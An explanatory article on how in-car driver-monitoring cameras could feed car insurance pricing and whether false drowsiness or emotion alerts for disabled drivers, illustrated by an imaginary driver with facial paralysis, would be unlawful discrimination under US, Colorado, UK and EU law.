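A driver whom the camera often misreads could lose more by being unable to use FSD. Tesla gives every mile driven with FSD a score of 100 and, in some states, includes those miles when it sets the premium. Someone who scores 80 in manual driving and uses FSD for half their miles has a combined score of 90. If false warnings made them give up FSD, their score would fall to 80. They can avoid a forced disengagement by taking over before the car switches FSD off, but the miles they then drive manually still count at 80. According to Tesla's manual, five forced disengagements suspend FSD for a week, although the car removes one from the count after three and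 a half days without another.

This is the clearest documented route from a cabin camera to a car insurance premium, established by combining Tesla's own pages. Nobody appears to have documented a disabled driver paying more because of it. The formula has no term for emotion or drowsiness.

An earlier version of Tesla's score also counted forward collision warnings, which sound when the car expects to hit something ahead. Drivers complained that false warnings had raised their premiums, and some began a class action in 2023. Electrek's *Tesla Insurance stops penalizing forward colision warnings after getting sued* reports that Tesla removed the warnings from version 2.2 of the score in 2025. The company did not announce the change or say that the lawsuit had caused it. A safety alert designed to be cautious can raise premiums when an insurer counts every alert against the driver.

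### Cameras in fleets

Cameras can also affect a fleet's premium indirectly. Insurers often base the premium partly on the fleet's past claims, so a camera that prevents crashes can lower it without the insurer seeing any footage. Aksan (2026), who works for the fleet telematics seller Geotab, makes this case to fleet managers in *Cameras, Safety and Insurance*. The article is a sales argument and doesn't show how any insurer prices camera data.

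Commercial insurers are also interested in using telematics to help fleets prevent losses, according to Insurance Journal's *How Telematics Is Expanding the Role of Loss Control in Commercial Auto* (2026). No published fleet policy appears to price individual drivers on emotion or facial measurements, but an insurer could agree a discount with a large fleet that installs cameras, and the terms might never become public. Lorry drivers would not pay the fleet's premium themselves, but a manager who wanted to lower it would have a reason to discipline or replace drivers who trigger many alerts.

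### Patents and speculation

Insurers have patented much more than they are known to use. The first claim of State Farm's patent *Vehicle operator emotion management system and method* (Angal, Chan et al., 2018) covers sensors that measure the driver's body and software that scores how far each measurement departs from a "normal emotional state", then combines the scores into a "total impairment score". Insurance Thought Leadership's *Fascinating Patent Filing* reports that this score could help set individual insurance rates, and lists heart rate, grip on the steering wheel and arm movement among the possible signals.

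Scoring drivers by how far they depart from other people's normal range can disadvantage disabled drivers. A driver with a tremor, for example, may grip the wheel unusually on every journey, and such a score would count that as impairment.

Another State Farm patent covers assessing risk from drivers' gestures. InsuranceNewsNet's *New Allstate Patent Raises Worries About 'Spy Car'* describes a 2015 Allstate patent that lists eye position, head position and fatigue among the data an insurer might collect. These documents show that insurers considered such data years ago, but they don't show that anyone built the systems.

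More recent patents are less specific about faces. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, lists an Allstate in-vehicle assistant that would automate claims and offer discounts based on behaviour, but the short description doesn't mention emotion. InsuranceNewsNet's *Most insurance AI patents come from just 3 U.S. insurers, study finds* counts 166 AI patent filings by 30 large insurers since January 2023, mostly from State Farm, USAA and Allstate. Most AI patents, however, don't involve cameras in cars.

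MoneyGeek speculates that insurers may also seek data from future systems that detect drunk or impaired drivers. US law requires the national road safety regulator to set a standard for these systems, but in February 2026 the regulator reported that no technology in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the usual alcohol limit.

No published pilot appears to set private drivers' premiums using cabin-camera data, and no insurer has been shown to base premiums on drivers' emotions. Insurers explain their prices to regulators in rate filings, which could reveal more, but some states let companies keep the details of their scoring models confidential.

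### Whether driving scores predict claims

An insurer needs evidence that a score predicts claims better than the factors it already uses. *Telematics in Insurance Challenges and Limitations* (2025), a research review, notes that many studies of telematics report promising results. Such results don't necessarily show how much a new kind of data adds to those factors.

*Predictive modeling for driver insurance premium calculation* (2025) used about a year of data from 354 commercial drivers to predict whether a driver would make a claim. Adding information from driver-assistance systems and about where people drove reduced the best model's log loss from 0.59 to 0.51. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, so lower is better. The improvement is roughly like raising the typical probability the model gave to the correct outcome from 55% to 60%.

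The extra data did not significantly improve predictions of how many claims drivers made. An insurer needs to predict both the number and the cost of claims to set a premium, so the result is encouraging but limited. The sample was also small, and commercial drivers may differ from private ones.

Tesla has far more data, and says it based version 3.0 of its score on more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. But its estimates still changed between versions. A forced disengagement raised predicted collisions by 32% in version 2.2 and by 18% in version 3.0. Part of the difference may be because the new version predicts only collisions in miles driven without FSD. But for a driver who was wrongly penalised, the change still nearly halved the estimated increase in risk from the same event.

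### What happened to premiums in Maryland

The Maryland regulator also asked how telematics affected prices at renewal. Its 2023 figures cover 263,703 policies in programmes that could change the premium then.

| Change in 2023 | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 82,170 | 31% |
| Increase | 62,233 | 24% |
| No change | 119,300 | 45% |

In these figures, the regulator counted only the effect of telematics, so a driver whose telematics factor rose was recorded as having an increase even if the premium fell for another reason. The "no change" group is also too large, because it includes people who joined in 2023 but did not renew until 2024.

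The Maryland Insurance Administration concludes that policyholders had only about a 31% chance of a lower premium from enrolling. This probably understates how many people benefited, because many of the insurers keep a driver's score constant unless the driver asks for new monitoring. Someone who earned a 15% discount during the first few months and kept it could therefore appear as "no change" at renewal, despite saving money every year. However, the figures also leave out people who cancelled their policy or left the programme during the year, perhaps after a poor score, and this biases the estimate upward.

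The figures also omit the size of the changes, so they can't show whether drivers saved money overall. But increases are common, since 43% of the telematics factors that changed became less favorable to the driver. The Maryland Insurance Administration later testified that it received many complaints from people who did not understand or agree with the reasons for a change in their premium.

### The case for pricing on behaviour

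Insurers have a good argument for usage-based insurance. Without it, they rely heavily on characteristics such as age and, in most US states, credit history. A careful 19-year-old pays for other teenagers' crashes, and someone who misses a loan payment may pay more for car insurance without driving any worse. Telematics gives both a chance to show they drive safely.

Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America told Consumer Reports that telematics "offers substantial promise" because it could match prices to risk more closely and replace harmful socioeconomic factors, but he also warned of serious privacy concerns. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), insurers collect the data but exaggerate the savings and keep using those socioeconomic factors. If so, a driver with poor credit gets only part of the benefit of a good driving score.

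Telematics could also be fairer than police records. California's insurers may judge a driver's safety record only from traffic convictions and crashes in which the driver was mainly at fault. A bill to change this, the California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), cites a study of several cities. The study found that police made more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after allowing for differences in speeding, but that speeding measured by telematics was not correlated with a neighbourhood's racial make-up. This is a strong argument for measuring speed directly, although the study did not test an insurer's complete score.

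The bill's sponsor, Tina McKinnor, says it would encourage safer driving. The California Department of Insurance and consumer advocates oppose it because of concerns about privacy, transparency and bias, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026). The July 2026 version would let drivers volunteer for telematics pricing but exclude biometric information and recordings of people in the car.

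Insurers also argue that feedback prevents crashes. An APCIA spokesman says in Insurance Business' *Maryland insurance commissioner expresses support for telematics bill* that telematics lowers premiums by encouraging safer driving and makes accidents less likely. This is plausible, because drivers who lose money by braking hard have a reason to keep a longer distance. But comparing the crashes of drivers who volunteer for telematics with those of other drivers would not prove it, since careful drivers have more to gain by volunteering. A better test would give feedback to a random half of the volunteers and compare the two halves' crashes.

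### Whether the argument extends to faces

The case for telematics is strongest when a sensor measures behavior the driver can change. An accelerometer can measure hard braking accurately, though not its cause. Gaze has some of the same advantages, because drivers can choose to stop reading messages and a camera that measures their gaze correctly could give them useful feedback.

Drowsiness is less under a driver's control, but people can often decide not to drive when tired. If alerts were accurate, an insurer could reasonably argue that frequent drowsy driving should cost more. Ruth's false alerts are different because her face triggers them, so she can't avoid them by sleeping more or driving better. She could only cover the camera or stop using the car.

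The argument applies least well to emotion labels. In the earlier example, a driver who was angry for 40 of 1,000 minutes had 58 minutes labelled as angry, 48 of them wrongly. A second driver who is never angry but also scowls in 5% of calm minutes would have 50 minutes labelled as angry. If anger doubles the risk of a crash, the first driver's overall risk is 4% higher than the second's, and the insurer would have to detect this from a difference of 8 labelled minutes in 1,000.

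Ordinary differences in people's faces would easily hide it. A third driver, who is also never angry but squints in 7% of minutes, would get 70 "angry" labels. An insurer that priced by the number of labels would charge this driver the most, even though the angry driver is riskier.

If drivers who are often labelled "angry" make more claims, the label can be useful for pricing, whatever explains the link and whether or not the drivers are angry. Insurers already use credit history without showing how it causes crashes. But an insurer that justifies the label this way can't also claim that drivers are paying for their own behaviour. A label that predicts claims for most people may also still fail for people whose faces move differently.

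### How to test a score for a group

To find out whether a score treats disabled drivers fairly, an insurer should compare the claims of disabled and non-disabled drivers who have the same score. If the score works equally well for both groups, people with a score of 66 should average about the same number of claims per year whether or not they are disabled. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a lower average for disabled drivers could reflect either misreading or a real difference in risk.

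Suppose 1,000 disabled drivers with that score make 40 claims in a year, and 1,000 other drivers with the same score make 60. If the average claim costs $10,000, the insurer needs $400 from each disabled driver and $600 from each of the others to cover their claims. Charging everyone $600 would overcharge each disabled driver by $200, or 50%. False alerts would produce this pattern if they gave safe disabled drivers the same score as riskier people.

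An insurer that combined the two groups would charge everyone the average cost. If the groups were the same size, that would be $500, a quarter more than the disabled drivers' cost of $400. But people with a particular facial condition would be a tiny share of customers. If they made up 1% of the people with that score, the combined price would be $598, and they would be overcharged by $198.

The test could also show that the score sets the disabled drivers' premiums too low, as it would if they made 80 claims, and an honest insurer would have to accept that result too. The groups should also be similar in mileage, location, type of car and cover, because any of these could explain a difference in claims.

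Even 1,000 drivers in each group is barely enough, because chance can considerably change such small numbers of claims. If the groups have 40 and 60 claims, a 95% confidence interval for the overcharge runs from about 0% to 124%. With 10,000 drivers in each group and the same claim rates, it would run from about 32% to 70%, which is clear evidence of a problem.

Any single insurer may have too few customers with a rare condition to detect a problem. If one driver in 1,000 has the condition, an insurer would need to monitor a million drivers to find 1,000 who have it, and their scores would vary. Insurers could combine several years of claims or group similar conditions. But a group that mixed facial palsy with deafness could hide a problem that affected only drivers with one of those conditions.

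Insurers rarely know which customers are disabled. They have little reason to ask about a drooping eyelid, and a customer may refuse to answer for fear of paying more. A licensing authority may have no record of the condition if it does not affect driving. Claims files contain some medical details, but mainly about people who were injured in crashes, so insurers can't use them to count similar drivers who never made a claim. Researchers can sometimes estimate customers' race from their surnames and addresses, but these would not identify someone with facial palsy.

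An insurer could estimate the condition from the camera's measurements, but it would then be inferring a disability the driver had not disclosed. It would be safer for disabled volunteers to give their details to an independent research body. Insurers would send that body scores and claims for all their customers under coded identities. The body would match the records and publish only the totals for each group, so the insurers would not learn which customers were disabled.

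## When a higher premium is unlawful disability discrimination

False drowsiness alerts raise Ruth's premium to $1,725 a year, while her neighbour pays $1,275. Her insurer never asked about disability and doesn't know about her facial paralysis. No court appears to have decided a case like hers, so whether the higher premium is unlawful depends on how judges and regulators would apply laws written for more familiar kinds of pricing.

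Daniel, another imaginary driver, is licensed and has a sleep disorder that treatment only partly controls. The camera records as many alerts for him as for Ruth, but he really is drowsy, and drivers like him cost the insurer 35% more than the neighbour does. Like Ruth, he pays $1,725. The insurer used the same formula for both, but only Ruth's premium is based on a mistake.

### State rating law and the actuarial defence

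US states regulate car insurance, and their rating laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers discriminate whenever they charge a teenager more than a 40-year-old, but these laws forbid only unfair discrimination. Under the usual definition, a price difference is unfair if it does not equitably reflect a difference in expected losses and expenses, after allowing for practical limitations. This gives insurers the actuarial defence, which holds that a higher price is lawful if the customers who pay it cost more to insure.

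Daniel's premium passes easily. Ruth's should fail because her expected losses are the same as her neighbour's, but insurers set rates for classes of drivers, not individuals. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drivers in the $1,725 class have false alerts like Ruth's and should pay $1,275. The correct average premium for the class is then $1,720.50, so a regulator who checked the $1,725 rate would find it only $4.50 too high.

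The insurer has a fair point, since no classification is right about everybody. Ruth's best reply is that the error in her case recurs on every journey because of a physical condition, so it doesn't even out over time as random errors would. The insurer could also correct it once she reported it.

Ruth may have a simpler argument. Insurers file their rates and rules with the state regulator and must apply them as filed. If the filed surcharge is for drowsy driving, the insurer misapplied the rule, because Ruth was awake. The argument fails if the surcharge is for drowsiness alerts, because the insurer then applied the rule correctly.

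Many rating laws let customers ask an insurer to review how it applied its rating system, and then appeal to the state's insurance commissioner. This is much cheaper than a lawsuit. A court may also reject a refund claim under the filed-rate doctrine, which bars damages that would in effect replace a rate the regulator has accepted.

An actuarially sound insurance rate can still be unlawful. In *Hartford v. Insurance Commissioner* (1984), a young man had complained that he paid more for car insurance than a woman would have. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner rejected the insurer's sex-based rates, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision even though the insurer had data to support the rates. The court read "unfairly discriminatory" in light of the state constitution's guarantee of equality between the sexes. That guarantee doesn't mention disability, so Ruth could cite the case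 only for the broader point about actuarially sound rates.

### Whether the Americans with Disabilities Act reaches prices

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans disability discrimination by businesses open to the public, and it lists an "insurance office" as one such business. Ruth would first have to show that she has a disability, meaning an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Congress told courts in 2008 to read this definition broadly. Facial paralysis that affects eating, speaking or closing an eye would probably qualify.

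When Ziegler (2002) examined the law in *Safe, but Not Sound*, the federal appeals courts were split on whether Title III covers the terms of an insurance policy or only access to the office that sells it. The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the split since.

In *Pallozzi v. Allstate Life* (1999), the insurer had refused to sell a married couple a joint life insurance policy because of their mental illnesses. The appeals court in New York held that Title III regulates the sale of policies, subject to the ADA's special provision for insurance. The Chicago appeals court took a narrower view the same year in *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha*. The insurer's health policies capped lifetime benefits for AIDS-related conditions at $25,000 or $100,000, compared with $1 million for other illnesses. Mutual of Omaha conceded that it could not justify the caps actuarially but still won. The court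 reasoned that a camera shop may not turn away disabled customers but need not stock cameras designed for them, and that an insurer likewise need not change its product.

Ruth's complaint fits neither case neatly. She could buy the policy she wanted, but she objects to paying more than her neighbour for the same cover. That looks more like a shop charging a disabled customer extra than a shop declining to stock a special camera, which might help her even in Chicago. But some appeals courts also require a connection to a physical place, which could defeat her claim if she bought the policy online.

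If Title III does apply, the insurer can turn to the ADA's insurance provision, often called the safe harbour. This provision, *42 USC 12201*, protects underwriting, classifying and administering risks in ways "based on or not inconsistent with State law", unless the insurer uses it as a "subterfuge" to evade the ADA. The ADA's employment rules contain the same wording. Federal guidance on those rules, reproduced on the website Corada, explains that Congress did not intend to disrupt how insurers classify risks and set prices under state regulation, even if the result disadvantages disabled people.

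Because of the safe harbour, the outcome depends on state law. State law allows prices that reflect expected losses, so Daniel's insurer can easily rely on the safe harbour. Ruth's insurer can do so only if her surcharge is consistent with the state's ban on unfair discrimination, which again raises the dispute over whether a rate must be accurate for her class or for her individually.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire followed these two steps in *Doukas v. Metropolitan Life* (1996), deciding first whether Title III covered the insurer's practices and then whether the safe harbour protected them. A woman with bipolar disorder had been unable to buy mortgage disability insurance because of her medical history. According to a case summary by ILRU, a Texas disability research centre, the court held that Title III covers underwriting and that she could show subterfuge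 without proving a conscious intent to discriminate. Other courts require proof of intent, which Ruth could hardly provide because her insurer knows nothing about her face.

The EEOC, the federal agency for discrimination at work, says in its guidance on employers' health plans that whoever relies on the safe harbour must prove that it applies. But they have to prove this only after the EEOC has found a "disability-based distinction", and a rule about drowsiness alerts does not mention disability.

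### Proving harm from a neutral rule

Ruth would therefore have to argue disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that doesn't mention the group. Title III covers criteria and methods of administration that "have the effect of discriminating". The Supreme Court's leading decision on disability and neutral rules, *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), concerned an older law and went against the disabled claimants. Tennessee had limited its public health programme's hospital coverage to 14 days a year. Of the disabled patients in the programme, 27.4% needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients. The Court allowed the limit because disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same 14 days as everyone else.

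Ruth's insurer could similarly say that she gets the same policy under the same formula. She would answer that a day in hospital is the same unit for every patient, but a drowsiness alert is much weaker evidence about her than about her neighbour.

Even with a sympathetic judge, Ruth would need figures showing that people with facial paralysis receive more false alerts and pay more as a result, and that their insurance claims do not explain the higher premiums. Only the supplier and the insurer have these records. They may never have counted drivers like her, and comparing claims at the same score would take thousands of such drivers. Federal agencies are also unlikely to gather the evidence for her, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. The order did not take away people's right to sue.

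Ruth could avoid the statistics by requesting a change for herself. Title III requires businesses to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs them, unless the change would fundamentally alter what they offer. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court required a professional golf tour to let a player with a circulatory disorder ride in a cart, although its rules required everyone to walk. The Court considered his circumstances rather than those of golfers in general. Ruth could ask her insurer to ignore drowsiness alerts when it calculates her score, and support the request with a doctor's letter. The insurer would lose nothing useful, because the alerts have almost no connection to how she drives. Daniel's request would be weaker, since his alerts do predict claims.

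The insurer could still invoke the safe harbour against either request, and Ruth would have to disclose her condition to make hers. If she won a private Title III case, the court could order the insurer to change its practice and pay her legal fees, but it couldn't award her damages. A court can award damages only if the US Attorney General brings the case, and even then the enforcement section published by govinfo, the federal document service, excludes punitive damages.

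### Colorado's law on outside data and algorithms

Colorado has gone further than the general rating laws. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on grounds including race, sex and disability in any insurance practice. Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) also covers discrimination through outside data, algorithms and predictive models. Discrimination is unfair under this definition when the data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

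The definition doesn't require intent, so it doesn't matter that the insurer never asked Ruth about her face. The third part of the definition distinguishes her case from Daniel's. Suppose drivers with facial paralysis pay $1,725 and otherwise similar drivers pay $1,275.

| Extra cost of their claims | Part of the $450 that losses explain | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $450 |
| 10% | $127.50 | $322.50 |
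| 35% | About $446 | About $4 |

Drivers with Daniel's disorder would be in the last row. Colorado's statute does not define how much excess is "reasonable". An insurer could therefore defend a small gap as statistical noise, but it would struggle to defend a $450 gap with no difference in claims.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's detailed rules for life insurers to health insurers and private car insurers, effective 15 October 2025. For car insurers, the outside data it covers explicitly includes telematics, biometric data and risk scores that the insurer or another company derives from them. Its definition of connected devices excludes those that need human intervention to collect the data, so a cabin camera that sends alerts automatically would be included.

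Insurers that use such data must keep an inventory of their data and models, monitor how the models perform and remain responsible for what their suppliers provide. From 1 July 2026, car insurers must also submit an annual compliance report signed by an officer.

But the regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only "with respect to race". The April 2025 draft had dropped that limit and would have covered disability, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*. The final text restored the limit. Colorado's general ban on unfair discrimination still protects disabled drivers, but no rule yet requires a car insurer to check whether its model harms them.

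Even for race, the prescribed testing has not begun. The compliance firm ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that Colorado reissued a bulletin on 10 June 2026 excusing insurers from describing their quantitative tests in annual reports until the state adopts standards for them.

Two less prominent requirements could help Ruth sooner, and neither depends on her proving discrimination. Insurers must have procedures to ensure that outside data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate for its intended purpose", words that were not in the 2023 version for life insurers. An insurer that bought drowsiness alerts without checking how often they are wrong would have trouble meeting that standard. Insurers must also give customers who complain the information they need to take meaningful action against an adverse decision.

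This law makes insurers' submissions to the state confidential, exempt from subpoena and inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner can use them in an enforcement case, but Ruth's lawyer could not obtain the state's copy. This encourages insurers to be frank with the regulator but makes private claims harder. The law also excludes most commercial policies, so it would not cover the insurance on most lorry fleets.

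### The insurance commissioners' guidance

NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, has taken a lighter approach. NAIC (2023) reminded insurers in its model bulletin on AI that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with all existing insurance laws, including those on unfair discrimination. The bulletin interprets those laws and is not a model statute (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). It therefore gives Ruth no new right, but her insurer can't use the fact that a supplier's algorithm set her price as an excuse. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had guidance or rules of their own (NAIC, 2026).

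NAIC asked for views on a possible model law in May 2025, as Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* reports. NAIC has since concentrated on questionnaires that state examiners can send to insurers. A draft of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists 25 types of data that an insurer's models might use, including driving behaviour, telematics, voice analysis, and facial or body "detection / recognition / analysis". An examiner who sent this list to every car insurer in a state could find out whether any of them uses cabin-camera data.

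The list also includes reasonable accommodations that customers have requested or received. Checking for these is sensible because an insurer could otherwise treat Ruth's request to have her alerts ignored as a further sign of risk.

The draft has weak points for a driver like her. Insurers set their own criteria for high-risk models, and the detailed questions about accuracy and unfair discrimination cover only those models. The draft defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as one that violates regulatory standards, so an insurer that believes its surcharge is lawful could honestly report none. Examiners may also leave out systems below a financial threshold, and overcharging a few hundred people would not noticeably affect a large insurer's accounts. A separate category for models that directly affect consumers reduces the threshold problem.

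Twelve states began piloting the questionnaires in March 2026, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) says the supplement is not a law, a rating or a certificate. NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its autumn national meeting (NAIC, 2026), but no result appears to have been published by early December.

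### The Equality Act in Great Britain

The *Equality Act 2010* bans disability discrimination in services, including insurance, in England, Wales and Scotland. The ban covers the terms on which a company provides a service, which avoids the American dispute over whether the law covers the terms of an insurance policy or only access to the insurer's office. To count as a disability, an impairment must have a substantial effect on day-to-day activities and last, or be likely to last, at least 12 months. Most cases of Bell's palsy clear up sooner, but Ruth's paralysis is permanent. A severe disfigurement counts as having a substantial effect without further proof.

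If Ruth lived in Leeds, she would have three possible claims, and the insurer's ignorance of her disability would matter in only one.

**Discrimination arising from disability** (section 15) is unfavourable treatment because of something that results from the disability. Ruth's palsy narrows her eye, the narrow eye causes alerts, and the alerts raise her premium. She does not need to show that anyone else was treated better. But the insurer has a defence if it did not know about her disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

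Ruth can remove that defence by writing to her insurer about her palsy. In *City of York Council v Grosset* (2018), a school had dismissed a teacher with cystic fibrosis for showing pupils an 18-rated film. It knew about his illness but not that stress linked to it had affected his judgement. The Court of Appeal held that knowing about the disability was enough to defeat the defence. An insurer that knows about Ruth's palsy could not defend the premium at her next renewal by saying that it hadn't connected the palsy with the alerts.

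**Indirect discrimination** (section 19) occurs when a company applies a neutral rule that disadvantages people who share a disability, including the person complaining, and cannot justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It doesn't matter whether the company knew about the disability. Ruth's group must consist of people with her disability, not disabled people in general. This means her problem can't be hidden in an average that includes deaf drivers, but there will be few people to count.

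Ruth would not have to explain how the software works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to show why. This helps a driver who can show that the software produces more alerts for faces like hers but has no access to the code.

**Reasonable adjustments** (section 20) are changes that remove a substantial disadvantage. Eduverse's *Reasonable adjustments, services and schools* reproduces the duty as it stood in July 2026. Service providers must anticipate the needs of disabled customers, so an insurer can't wait for a complaint. It could, for example, give Ruth a neutral score for alertness or let her submit the clip that triggered an alert. It must not charge her for the adjustment.

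Schedule 3 contains an exception for insurers. They may treat a disabled customer differently if they act on information that is relevant to the risk and from a source they can reasonably rely on, and if the treatment itself is reasonable. *Are insurance policies covered by the Equality Act?*, from the advice service Sight Advice FAQ, gives the example of a report or data about someone that justifies a higher premium or a refusal.

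This wording distinguishes Ruth's case from Daniel's better than the American rating laws do, because it concerns the quality of the information as well as the average cost of a class. Daniel's insurer could point to accurate alerts and to claims data for drowsy drivers, but it would still have to show that the amount was reasonable. A 35% surcharge that matches his expected claims is probably reasonable, but the same evidence probably wouldn't justify doubling his premium.

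Ruth's insurer could argue that drowsiness is relevant to crashes and that it trusted an established supplier. A court might accept this for her first premium, especially if the insurer had asked for test results and received good ones. The argument would be much less convincing if the supplier had never tested the system on people with facial palsy, or if the insurer kept charging the same amount after Ruth sent proof that she was awake. Insurers can use imperfect data under the exception, but they take a legal risk if they ignore evidence that the data is wrong.

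Ruth would sue in the county court, normally within six months. Once she proves facts from which the court could infer discrimination, the insurer has to disprove it. Compensation can include injury to feelings, so a British claim may be worth more than the overcharge.

### Disputing the record

An American driver can also dispute the record without mentioning disability. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers consumer reports like those from LexisNexis and Verisk. If an insurer charges a driver more because of such a report, it must tell the driver, name the company that supplied the report, and explain the driver's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The driver has 60 days to request the copy.

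The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that an insurer has to send this notice only if the customer pays more than they would have if the insurer had not looked at the report. Ruth should receive a notice at $1,725 because her neutral premium is $1,500. If slightly fewer alerts moved her into the $1,500 band, she would not, even though false alerts would still be costing her the discount that her neighbour receives. Most courts also hold that customers can't sue over a missing notice, which leaves enforcement to regulators.

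The reporting company must show Ruth the information in her file when she requests it, but the law lets it withhold risk scores. She might see every alert but not the score of 66 used to set her price.

Ruth can dispute any entry for free. The reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete whatever is inaccurate or cannot be verified. It must also pass the dispute to the carmaker that supplied the data, which has to investigate too. Ruth says she wasn't drowsy, but the companies will probably check only whether the car sounded an alert at 14:32. The carmaker's log will show that it did, so the reporting company may mark the entry "verified". Several appeals courts treat an entry as inaccurate if it is technically correct but seriously misleading. That would help Ruth if the report presented alerts as periods of drowsy driving, but less so if it called them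 "system alerts".

Disputing entries could still lower Ruth's premium, because the imaginary insurer prices in bands. At three false alerts per 100 miles, she would have 150 over 5,000 miles. She would need 20 deleted to reach the $1,500 band and 70 to reach her neighbour's $1,275. Proving she was awake on 70 separate occasions would be hopeless without video, so she would do better to dispute the whole category on the ground that the system cannot read her face.

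If a reporting company breaks these rules, the driver can sue for her losses, or for $100 to $1,000 if the violation was wilful. None of this applies to an insurer that collects the data through its own app or device, because its record of its own customer is not a consumer report. A carmaker that sends an insurer only its own data about a driver may fall outside the Act for a similar reason.

### What Ruth would have to obtain

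| Evidence | What it would prove | Likely source | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alerts, with times and places | The camera's output reached the insurer | The consumer report or the carmaker | The insurer may hold only a score |
| The score and rating factor | The alerts added $450 | The insurer, through a rating review | The law doesn't always require it to disclose the score |
| The rate filing | Whether the insurer may price on alerts, and on what evidence | The state insurance department | Parts may be confidential |
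| The error rate for faces like hers | The alerts are wrong more often for people with her disability | The supplier, through a court order | Nobody may have measured it |
| Medical evidence | She has a disability, and it narrows her eye | Her doctor | She has to reveal it |

Even many false alerts are not evidence that Ruth's premium is discriminatory if the insurer did not use them as a rating factor. To check this, she needs the insurer to recalculate her premium with the alerts removed and everything else unchanged.

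Ruth can collect some evidence of errors herself. She could drive 200 miles in daylight after a good night's sleep, with a passenger watching her throughout. At 40 miles an hour this takes five hours, or 60 five-minute stretches. A car that gives a false alarm in 2% of stretches would produce about one alert. If Ruth gets six, the chance of such a car producing at least that many is about 0.13%, assuming the alerts are independent. The test would show that the system misreads her, and together with her doctor's letter it might be enough for a reasonable modification or adjustment. It wouldn't establish a pattern among people with facial palsy, which a disparate-impact or indirect discrimination claim requires. Perhaps 20 people from a patients' organisation could repeat the drive to look for one.

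The insurer would be entitled to test this evidence. It could ask whether the drive resembled Ruth's usual journeys, since someone alert at noon may be drowsy at midnight. It could also check whether the alerts from her everyday driving cluster late at night, as Daniel's might, or occur at all hours, as they would if a drooping eyelid caused them. If it had made that comparison before sending the bill, it could have found the mistake without knowing anything about her face.

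## Laws on cabin cameras and emotion recognition

The European Union requires new vehicles to monitor where the driver is looking, and it restricts what the system may record. Its general AI law regulates detecting a driver's anger much more strictly than detecting fatigue. In the United States, Congress has ordered technology that can stop an impaired driver, but the detailed rules don't exist yet. Limits on camera data there come mainly from individual states.

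### The EU mandate and the off switch

Since 7 July 2026, every new car, bus, van and lorry sold in the EU has needed a system that warns a distracted driver. The requirement began two years earlier for newly approved vehicle types, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023). Owners of older vehicles don't have to fit one. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* puts the number of vehicles affected at about 15 million a year.

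The law requires the vehicle to monitor the driver's gaze but does not require a camera, because the Commission wanted the rules to be technology-neutral. However, a camera is the practical way to track someone's eyes.

The system switches itself on above 20 km/h, and the driver must be able to turn it off by hand. However, the carmaker decides whether the driver can turn off the monitoring, the warnings or both. If the driver can turn off only the warnings, the camera keeps monitoring them after they do so. Whatever the driver has turned off comes back on the next time the car starts.

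Two less prominent requirements matter to disabled drivers. The carmaker's approval documents must explain how the system can be tuned if the vehicle is adapted for a driver with special needs. The carmaker must also tell drivers which conditions keep the system from detecting enough of the face to work well, though a page in the manual will do. Ruth's car isn't adapted, and neither requirement gives her a right to a calibrated system.

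The rules also limit data. The system must work without identifying anyone in the vehicle, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, "within a closed-loop system". The European Commission does not define that term in the rules, but it ordinarily means that data passes from the camera to the software to the warning and goes no further. Article 6 of the parent law, Regulation 2019/2144, explicitly requires the system to delete the data immediately after processing and bars third parties from ever having access to it. The same limits cover the mandatory drowsiness warning, so a false alert about Ruth from either system cannot lawfully reach a data broker.

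### Who checks the closed loop

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve it, relying on tests by a designated technical service. The technical service must confirm that the distraction warning meets all the technical requirements, including the data limits. But its spot-check only measures whether the car detects long glances, and the documents the carmaker must supply include nothing about what the system stores or sends. The technical service therefore has no prescribed way to test the closed loop it must confirm. Later roadworthiness inspections can check the failure light and the software's integrity, but the rules don't require inspectors to look for uploads.

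Once a car is on sale, data protection authorities can investigate what it does with personal data, but the vehicle rules don't require them to examine each model.

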